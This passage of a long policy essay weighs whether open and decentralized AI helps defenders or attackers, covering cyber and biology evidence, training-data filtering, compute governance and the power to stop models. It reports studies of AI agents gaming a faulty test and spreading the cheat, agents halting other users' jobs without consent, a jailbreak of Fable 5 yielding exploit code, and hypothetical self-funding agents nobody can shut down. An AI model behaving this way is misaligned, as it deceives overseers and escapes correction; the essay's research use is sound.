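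Hugging Face advised other organizations to choose and check such a model before they need it, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

### Trusted access and its limits

A developer can instead lift restrictions for defenders whose identity and purpose it has checked. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave it only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Hugging Face later joined a trusted-access program too.

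Programs like this give defenders the head start that Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula favors. But the developer decides who counts as a defender, so a volunteer who maintains obscure but widely used software may never get an invitation. A government can also cut off access, as the Trump administration did with two other Anthropic models in June.

The head start lasted about five months. By September, Z.ai had published GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, reports that it built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues found its safeguards weak and concluded that it significantly increased what malicious hackers could do, though they acknowledged that it could also help defenders. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing center had also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable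 open-weight model.

Defenders should expect a head start of roughly that length. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025, as The Decoder reports. Trailing models can still be dangerous. In a test by the British institute and its American counterpart, Kimi K3 was given initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated network and completed a 32-step attack in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed. An attacker with enough computing power can make up for that low success rate by running the model hundreds of times.

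The feared wave of attacks hasn't been visible so far. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who wrote on October 6 that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after its release. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. It counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used. When Hugging Face first disclosed its own intrusion, it didn't know which model was responsible, and it found out only because OpenAI came forward.

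### The PHP flaws

A better test of whether defenders can repair flaws before attackers exploit them came in October 2026. Security researchers using OpenAI and Google models had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reported the release of fixes on October 21. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

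By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

Defenders did well here because they found the flaws first, a complete fix existed, and many site owners acted quickly. The leading OpenAI and Google models are closed, so the episode is stronger evidence for giving defenders capable AI than for publishing weights.

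As AI improves, defenders will be under more pressure to install fixes quickly. Suppose ten million sites have a flaw, and half of those still vulnerable install the fix each day. An attacker who needs five days to build a working attack will find about 310,000 sites still open. If AI cuts that time to one day, the attacker will find five million. AI can also speed up writing the fix, but owners still have to install it, and many are slow for reasons unrelated to AI.

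### What the biology trial found

Biology has far fewer real incidents, so researchers have to rely on experiments. In the largest public one, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025. Participants worked without instruction for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five laboratory tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was not known to cause disease.

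Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent in the other group, but that gap could be due to chance. People with AI also tended to get further through tasks they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

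The results fit the idea that written information isn't the main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because videos show how to perform the physical steps. The AI models often gave wrong answers on the task that required analyzing genetic sequences, and beginners may not have known enough to notice.

The developers' extra safety filters were off during the trial, so its results are relevant to open models of the same strength, which users can also run without such filters. In the hands of beginners, mid-2025 models probably added a modest amount of risk compared with the internet alone.

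But the trial can't rule out a meaningful effect even for that group. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. Because so few people succeeded with or without AI, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It also provides little evidence about people with training. A biologist can recognize a bad answer, ask a better question and carry out the advice, so the same model might help an expert more than a beginner. Participants had only four hours of practice with AI. They didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, as they would in a real attempt, which would make it harder than the trial. The models they used are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

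### How developers judge the biological risk

Developers have become more cautious than the trial alone would justify. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it tightened safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it "could not rule out" that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT Agent that summer.

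In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, for new kinds of these weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a sudden jump in advance.

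Treating a model as dangerous is a precaution and doesn't prove that anyone could build a weapon with it. Still, if open models also trail by four to seven months in biology, one as capable as Opus 5.5 could appear between January and April 2027, with no provider to monitor how people use it.

In biology, defenders have less to gain from such a model than they do in cybersecurity. Vaccines need trials and factories as well as designs, which is why Amodei expects defense to take years even in the best case. The protections in Buterin's d/acc, such as air filters, don't depend on publishing a powerful model. Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found that biology already favors offense and that AI may increase that advantage, though one study doesn't settle the matter.

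### Removing dangerous material before release

Some developers try to publish a model that is useful for nearly everything except the most dangerous work. The best-known recent attempt is Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026. As Moonshot trained the model further, its ability to exploit software flaws rose steadily. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced this to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in a later stage. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

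Moonshot then compared versions trained with and without the removal on an internal test that used recently disclosed flaws in real software. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
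| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal took away only about a sixth of the improvement over K3, so most of the model's hacking ability must have come from somewhere else, probably general programming skill. A developer can't remove that skill without ruining the model for its main purpose.

Maier praises Moonshot for publishing the comparison, which few developers do. The company defends the release by arguing that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, and that open access helps people check old code that rarely gets a security review. The first argument has the same weakness as marginal risk. The level Moonshot considers acceptable rises each time the closed models improve, whether or not anyone has fixed the old code.

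Removing dangerous knowledge may work better for biology, where that knowledge is more specialized. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out documents related to biological threats, about 8 percent of the main training text. The filtered models knew much less about those subjects than unfiltered models and did as well on others. When the researchers tried to put the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted more than ten times as long as models given safeguards after training.

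Filtering training data removes dangerous knowledge from a model but not its ability to read and reason, so the filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it, for instance through a search tool.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested the idea on specialized biological models, which developers usually publish. They trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Larger models are normally better at predicting what a mutation does. Filtered models gained only 36 percent of the usual improvement from size on viral proteins, but 99 percent on other proteins. The 36 percent is an average, and most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

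The protection was also cheap to undo. Even for the largest model, someone could restore the lost ability for about $80 of computing time. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filtering in O'Brien's language models would cost less than $100. Both figures are for someone who already has suitable data and knows how to use it, so the filter protects best when the missing data are hard to get. It may stop a beginner who downloads the model and asks it questions, but it is much less likely to hold up a trained team.

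Another technique concentrates dangerous knowledge in one part of the model during training, so the developer can remove that part. Maiwald and colleagues point out that one training run then produces two models, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. In his July statement for Anthropic, Amodei called recent work on such methods promising. If the removal proves hard to reverse, a developer could publish the reduced model's weights widely and still give vetted defenders the complete model.

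### Where the claim holds

The decentralizers' claim is most convincing for investigating attacks, where defenders need to handle dangerous material privately and a model somewhat behind the frontier is good enough. It is plausible for software that somebody maintains, especially if defenders get a few months with each new capability before the weights become public. It is much weaker for old devices and for organizations that don't install fixes, because attackers gain from the model while the owners may never use it.

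Wide access doesn't help defenders more than attackers in the case of faked intimate images. Nor does it for contagious pathogens once a model can substantially help an attacker, because vaccinating people takes time and deaths can't be reversed. The 2025 trial suggests that models hadn't reached that point for beginners, but nobody has published a comparable trial of trained users with late-2026 models.

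In cybersecurity, the most useful evidence would be records of how quickly attackers exploit flaws and how quickly owners repair them. If strong open-weight releases led to a lasting rise in the number of machines attacked before their owners patched them, the claim that wide access favors defenders would fail for maintained software too. The claim would become much stronger if defenders used the same models to repair flaws faster.

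Open release would be easier to defend in biology if a large trial found that current models gave trained people no real advantage, if someone built a filter that skilled teams couldn't undo, or if a country showed that it could develop a vaccine against an unfamiliar virus and deliver it to most of its people within weeks.

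## Can AI that nobody owns be stopped or corrected?

Defenders won't always keep up with attackers, and a model can also do harm that nobody intended. People may then need to withdraw the model, correct a fault in every copy, cut off a dangerous user or stop the computers it runs on. Who can still do these things depends on how the developers built and released the model.

### Who has the power to stop it

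| | Withdraw the model | Correct every copy | Cut off a user | Halt the computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer or its cloud provider |
| Downloaded open weights | Nobody | Nobody, since each holder decides whether to install a repair | Nobody, if the user owns the hardware | Each holder, or a cloud provider that rents them machines |
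| Federated project | The organizer, except for copies that participants keep | The organizer, for everyone who stays in the project | The organizer | The organizer for the shared work, and participants for their own machines |
| Token network | Nobody, once the weights are public | Voters or holders of the upgrade keys, except where operators refuse the change | Individual operators, though the user can try others | Each operator, for their own machines |

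The developer of a closed service has all four powers, and a government can order the developer to use them, as the Trump administration did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. But the developer has to notice the problem and want to fix it. OpenAI's control over its models did not prevent them from breaking into Hugging Face in July.

A federated project is almost as easy to stop while it is running. The organizer can shut out a participant, as Pluralis could in its 2026 run, and any correction it makes reaches the remaining participants in the next round. If the organizer publishes the finished weights, though, it can no longer stop or correct the copies people download.

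A token network can stop paying for a service, and many operators will probably then switch it off. But the network can't force them to, and anyone with the weights can keep running the model without pay. Changing the network's rules may also be slow, since the first approval alone could take up to seven days under Bittensor's proposed reform.

Bittensor was supposed to have no controlling entity, but three people held its upgrade keys, which made it easier to correct in practice. In an emergency, a regulator would call those three people. The more decentralized a network is, the fewer such people there are to call.

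### Why protection from censorship also protects faults

Being hard to shut down can be valuable. A government might order a developer to withdraw a model because it answers questions about official corruption, and a company might stop serving customers who compete with it. If thousands of independent operators run the model, neither can cut off access to it with a single order.

Now suppose the government gives the same order because the model recommends fatal doses of a common drug. The operators who ignored the order about corruption can ignore this one too, because the network's design makes orders hard to enforce whatever the reason for them. Some operators may also believe that the safety warning is an excuse for censorship.

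Joint control can make it easy to stop a faulty system but hard for a government to censor one. Suppose ten independent keyholders can shut a system down if six agree. Each has an 80 percent chance of recognizing a real fault in time, and a 20 percent chance of giving in when a government pressures them to censor the system. The keyholders would stop a faulty system about 97 percent of the time, and the government would succeed less than 1 percent of the time. If any one keyholder could stop the system alone, censorship would succeed 89 percent of the time. If all ten had to agree, they would stop a faulty system only 11 percent of the time.

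These figures assume that the keyholders decide independently, which they wouldn't if they all lived under the same government. The switch must also work on every copy of a model, so it can't protect against one whose weights are already public. Engineers would also have to build the switch, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips, found no prototype of a system that requires several parties' digital signatures before a large training run can start. Designers haven't settled what should happen when a signer doesn't respond.

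### Compute governance

When nobody can recall a model, governments may still be able to reach the machines that run it or those that would train its successor. Compute governance means overseeing AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Ansari gives three reasons for focusing on compute. Large training runs are detectable because they use so much power, governments can exclude people from advanced chips through export controls and licenses, and anyone with access to the records can count the operations. Weights and algorithms are much harder to track because people can copy them in minutes.

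All of this works best when training happens at a few very large sites. The largest runs used well over 100 megawatts in 2025, as much as about 80,000 households, according to Kryś and colleagues. A site that size needs a grid connection and cooling, and satellites can detect its buildings and heat. The supply of advanced chips is concentrated too, with fewer than two dozen factories making them in 2023.

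Several laws use the number of operations in training as a rough measure of danger. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to developers who train models with more than 10^26. A US executive order also required reports for training runs above 10^26, until the Trump administration revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that these rules rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

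The methods that already work are mostly administrative. Cloud companies know how many chips each customer rents and can suspend an account, and inspectors can visit a data center. But a customer can move to a provider in another country, and cloud companies have no power over machines they don't own.

Controls inside the chips would reach further. For example, a trusted server can send a chip a coded question and time the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within five milliseconds must be less than 750 kilometers away. Ansari thinks a software version of this check could be ready soon. Chips that stop working without a renewed license, like those in Buterin's proposed brake, would take much longer. Chipmakers would need 18 months to four years to develop comparable controls, and then about four more years to get enough new chips into use. Many governments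 would also refuse to depend on chips that a foreign power could disable.

### What happens when training spreads out

Kryś and colleagues consider how low-communication training could weaken this kind of oversight. The effects depend on whether one company spreads its work over several sites or a community pools its members' machines.

A company that links its data centers is somewhat harder to observe, because no single site shows the size of the whole project. It could also divide a run among several cloud providers so that none of them sees enough to report. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", and they think providers would need to share information to detect it. But one company is still in charge, so a regulator that discovers the run knows who must be told to stop.

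Shutdown is a harder problem with community training. In a true peer-to-peer network, the machines assign the work among themselves and replace any that drop out, so seizing a few of them would do little to stop the training. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training system was yet fully decentralized, though some developers wanted to build one. The large 2026 runs by Covenant AI and Pluralis weren't fully decentralized either.

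Decentralized training could also spread dangerous capabilities to more people. This would matter most if the companies that now publish model weights stopped doing so, because communities could train replacements. At present, those companies release far more capable models than any volunteer network does.

Authorities can still restrict some uses of a model after its weights are published. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a large model for many users takes specialized chips, usually in big data centers, where authorities can intervene. A criminal who wants thousands of copies working at once may therefore have to rent machines from a company that can cut him off. But if he needs only one copy of a small model, he can run it on a laptop.

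Kryś and colleagues also grant that decentralization could have benefits. Cheap models that many people own together could protect individuals and countries from losing economic and political power to a few AI companies. Countries could cooperate on a model without sending their data across borders. They take no position on whether decentralization is good overall, and they suggest that governments may not need to intervene if community models stay far behind the frontier and defenses improve.

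*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that splitting training across many small sites can weaken rules that depend on compute thresholds. Rahman recommends tracking chips, supporting whistleblowers, limiting how much computing power and memory anyone can hold without registering it, and using inspections, forensic accounting and ordinary intelligence work. Chip tracking is especially promising because scattered machines work less efficiently than a single cluster, so a developer that splits up its training needs more chips in total. If most chips are registered, this gives regulators more chances to notice.

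### Frontier models below the threshold

Compute thresholds can fail even when a developer trains in one place and reports everything honestly. Anthropic's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 4, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had taken under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that covers only models above 10^26 operations would miss them, no matter how well regulators could monitor the data centers.

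Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) that Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants rules to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

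David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). This is a real drawback for anyone who worries about concentration of power. The drawback would be smaller if developers had only light duties for models that tests found harmless.

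Lowering the number also helps only for a limited time. Rahman uses an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to reach a given level of performance in the main stage of training to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years. Slowing this progress would be difficult. Barnett (2025) examined 36 improvements used in two leading models and concluded that limits on computing alone probably wouldn't slow such progress dramatically.

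Kaplan's statement has worried people who want an international pause. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) discusses Plan A, a proposal for developers to publish their algorithms while governments monitor every cluster large enough to use them dangerously. If frontier models need less computing than the planners assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the word "most" allows that the strongest Claude models may have used more than 10^26, and that what matters is how much computing the dangerous abilities require.

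Volunteer networks are still far below that scale. Training Covenant-72B took about 1/200 of 10^26 operations. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, a network of the same size would need almost five years to match what 10^26 operations can produce today. Adding machines would shorten that time, but the leading companies would have advanced further by then.

Another option is to limit models' abilities instead of computing. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories hold back at agreed limits until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. The limits would depend partly on loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan welcomed the idea but warned that loss has drawbacks as a limit. It also leaves out what a model learns later in training, through reinforcement learning. A company can promise to wait, but a network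 without an owner has no one to make that promise and would need a vote that binds its operators.

### Programs with their own money

Kryś and colleagues think that AI agents, which pursue goals over many steps with little supervision, make the shutdown problem worse. An agent that could also pay its own bills might keep running after the person who started it had lost interest or tried to stop it. Cryptocurrency makes this easier to imagine because, while a bank account needs a person or company behind it, a program can store the secret key to a blockchain account, which is all it needs to spend the money.

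Some of what an AI without an owner would need already exists. Trading programs have moved cryptocurrency without anyone's approval for years. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in Bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on social media, although its creator, Andy Ayrey, still ran the project. In 2025 Coinbase introduced x402, which lets programs pay for online services with digital dollars. An AI agent with a budget can use it to buy data or computing time by itself.

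An AI agent that supports itself indefinitely and that nobody can switch off is still hypothetical. It would have to earn at least as much as it spends. With $10,000 and costs of $100 a day, it would last 100 days. Earning $60 a day would extend that to 250 days, and it would need to earn $100 a day to keep running indefinitely. Competitors could offer the same service with the same model, without paying to hide from anyone.

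The agent would also need a model that no provider could withdraw and machines that no host would shut down. If it relied on a closed model, the developer could cut it off. With open weights, it would still have to rent hardware, and the host could close its account. The companies that issue the main digital dollars can also freeze them.

Decentralized services could remove these obstacles one at a time. A network that rents out strangers' computers for tokens might have no one able to refuse a particular customer, and nobody can freeze Bitcoin in the same way. The combination can be hard to stop even if no single part is dangerous. The simplest precaution is for a person or company to keep a working key to the agent's money and machines, and to be legally responsible for what it does.

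### Do many AIs restrain a bad one?

If people can't switch off a harmful AI, other AIs might still contain it, as OpenAI's founders predicted in 2015. Three studies from October and November 2026 offer some evidence about behavior this prediction depends on, such as whether AI agents in a group resist a bad example, take responsibility for a shared danger and cooperate when their users want different things. All three studies used artificial settings, and none pitted an attacker's AI against a defender's.

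*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on whether cheating spreads, using 20,111 agents from six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. They could act honestly by submitting the correct code anyway or reporting the test, or they could cheat by writing code to satisfy the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

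In the first experiment, 7 percent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer approved only one cheat out of 172, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected.

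Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbors. He planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On the first problem, cheating rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others.

Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating, which gives the founders' hope some support. When they warned the others about the faulty test, cheating in the networks reached only 12 percent. In a separate test with teams, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after two warnings. Warnings worked much less well when a cheat was labeled as accepted by the automated check. Despite the warning, 82 percent of agents then cheated, compared with 20 percent when the cheat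 had no label.

The choice of model also mattered, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A network of different models might therefore resist cheating better than one made of copies of a weak model. Vaid planted the original cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheating also didn't persist in the large networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem.

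Agents may also fail to act because each treats safety as someone else's job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on two programming tasks and ten consulting tasks, using five Anthropic models. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so each one showed which goal its agents had put first.

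Each team had one manager and eight programmers, and each programmer worked on one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, discovered harm less often, and were less likely to fix it when they did. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. On the other programming task, a news recommender, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, only 3 points. A model's record on one task is therefore a poor predictor of its behavior on another.

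The most dependable remedy was to name one agent as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Naming a lead without writing down the requirements helped several models, but unevenly. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help.

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave the agents different users to serve, which is closer to a world of many independently owned AIs. They tested up to five models in 77 scenarios, where users shared a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for software changes. In each, they compared a single agent serving everyone with a team with one agent per user.

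The teams whose agents could exchange messages generally did worse. With the shared computing budget, Claude Opus 5 teams achieved 30 percent of the best possible result, compared with 64 percent for a single Opus 5 agent. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 percent. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent roughly four to seven times per trial, while Opus 5 never did. If agents this uncoordinated had to contain a dangerous AI, some might never join in and others might interfere with their allies.

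But the disadvantage could be overcome. At the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success from about 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent. A team lead helped with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders and bookings. For those, a check that made an agent read its messages before confirming the order worked better. Many independent agents can work well together, but they may need different rules for different tasks.

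A safety lead is harder to appoint when the agents belong to different people. In the sepsis teams, the lead could rewrite any agent's work because all nine agents served the same project. Independent owners would have to agree in advance to let someone else's agent overrule their own. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that systems that arise without a designer can't be counted on to have a lead. A token network could elect a lead and limit it to pausing a suspicious task for a few hours, but its members would have to accept a little central control, which many of them joined to avoid.

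## Does concentrated control create a danger that distribution reduces?

Members of a decentralized network have good reason to be wary of central control, because whoever can overrule everyone else's AI could use that power for their own benefit. A small group might use AI to seize power. People might also gradually lose influence to systems that no one in particular controls. Spreading AI more widely would do more to prevent a seizure of power than a gradual loss of influence.

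### Coups with fewer accomplices

Anyone trying to overthrow a government has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and any of them may refuse. When Soviet hard-liners tried to take power in August 1991, they failed partly because elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could remove this protection, even in established democracies.

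Suppose a plot needs 50 people, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is about 8 percent. If AI can do the work of all but three of them, that chance rises to 86 percent.

Davidson and colleagues think a head of government or a general could replace human staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. The head of an AI project could also build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass every security test and later turn on the government that bought them. Or senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could resist them.

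These scenarios assume that armed forces and governments will hand much of their work to AI. The last one also assumes that one project gets well ahead of the rest. If several rivals have comparable systems, a plotter who controls one system will face opponents who can use the others.

Publishing weights would help most against exclusive access. A parliament or a newspaper with a model close to the best could use it to look for signs of a plot. Publishing would help much less against an army of obedient machines, because downloading a model would not give a parliament soldiers. Inspectors could freely test published weights for secret loyalties, but a plotter could put the loyalty in a version that only the army receives.

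Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing the most capable systems with several independent groups and having governments buy AI for critical work from more than one supplier. Both measures distribute power over AI without releasing a model for anyone to download.

### Losing influence without a ruler

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the danger that people will lose influence over companies and governments without anyone plotting to take it. People have this influence partly through deliberate acts such as voting, striking and boycotting, and partly because companies need workers and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI becomes a better and cheaper substitute in nearly all these roles, people will lose the influence that comes from being needed, and their deliberate acts will probably become less effective too.

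In the United States, workers have received about 60 percent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Businesses make what people want largely because people earn wages to spend. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and workers receive 60. AI then expands it to 500 units, but workers receive only 20 percent. They are better off with 100 units, but the other 400 go elsewhere and shape what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford necessities.

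States could change in a similar way. Governments funded by oil can often ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might do the same. Rulers are also limited in what they can order because human police may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI police might not refuse, and AI surveillance could allow a government to stop a protest before it started.

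This outcome can happen without anyone wanting it, because countries face the same competitive pressure to hand decisions to AI as the thousand equal companies in Buterin's example. The usual checks can also backfire. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people can still buy things, but their income now comes from a state that no longer depends on them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. The argument does need AI to keep improving until it can replace people almost everywhere, but progress hasn't stalled so far, and a pause of a few years would delay the process without reversing it. A more doubtful assumption is that voters won't protect their position while they still can. Kulveit and colleagues reply that countries that hold back may fall behind those that don't, so protection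 would require international agreement. They suggest measuring the problem first, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. They also admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

Giving powerful AI to more owners would only add competitors. Spreading the income from AI would be more useful. If every household owned a share of the AI companies, people would still have money to spend after wages fell. But they would not regain the influence they had when their work was needed, so they could defend their shares only through laws and votes.

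### Who saw the danger first

Bostrom described both dangers in a 2002 paper on existential risks, 13 years before Musk and Altman founded OpenAI, so decentralizers did not discover them. He warned that a small group in control of the first superintelligence might set up a repressive world government. He also considered a future in which evolution slowly erodes human values, and Kulveit and colleagues cite the paper as an early account of gradual decline. Musk publicly recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014, so OpenAI's founders may have taken some of their fear of an AI monopoly from the field they are often contrasted with.

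Musk and Altman worried most about monopoly and Alexander about accidents, but other writers kept working on the question of power. In 2018 the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz examined how AI could concentrate wealth, and in 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control to systems that pursue whatever people can measure. Decentralizers deserve credit for insisting that concentrated control was an urgent danger and for trying to build alternatives, though OpenAI, the best-known alternative, became a concentration of power that people now worry about.

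### The June 2026 suspension

One case of concentrated control occurred on June 12, 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees.

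CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government had not ordered a general shutdown. But Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access to both models, including Americans'. Its other models stayed available.

The order cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and found that they could do the same. If that is right, the order withdrew Fable 5 while leaving the same ability available from a company that Washington doesn't control. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the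 safeguard failure, but it named the models, so others could check the claim.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing.

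The suspension is strong evidence that one government can cut off access to a model that people reach through one company. It took effect immediately, and the government didn't have to give Anthropic detailed reasons first. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the suspension as an escalation in the use of export controls.

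The shutdown is weaker evidence that such control leads to domination. It lasted less than three weeks, and customers could switch to another Anthropic model or to a competitor's. But OpenAI and Google are subject to the same government, so their models would offer little protection from a broader government order. Several closed suppliers in one country protect customers against a company's decisions much better than against the government's.

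The episode also shows why many people want governments to have this power. If Fable 5 really had given attackers a dangerous new ability, withdrawing it quickly would have been the right response. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but asked for a transparent process set by law and based on technical facts.

The threat of another order could affect Anthropic for longer than the order itself. Earlier in 2026, Bove writes, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a business the government could shut down. It therefore had good reasons to please the government even after it got its models back. Cooperation on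 testing may make AI safer, but a close relationship between one government and a few laboratories might also give a small group the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's structure concentrates control too. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the filing the company published on October 26, before it went public in November. Ordinary investors can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each but together can never have more than 49.9 percent of the votes. A single Class F share has the other 50.1 percent on almost every matter shareholders decide. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders holds that share, and issuing more stock can't dilute it.

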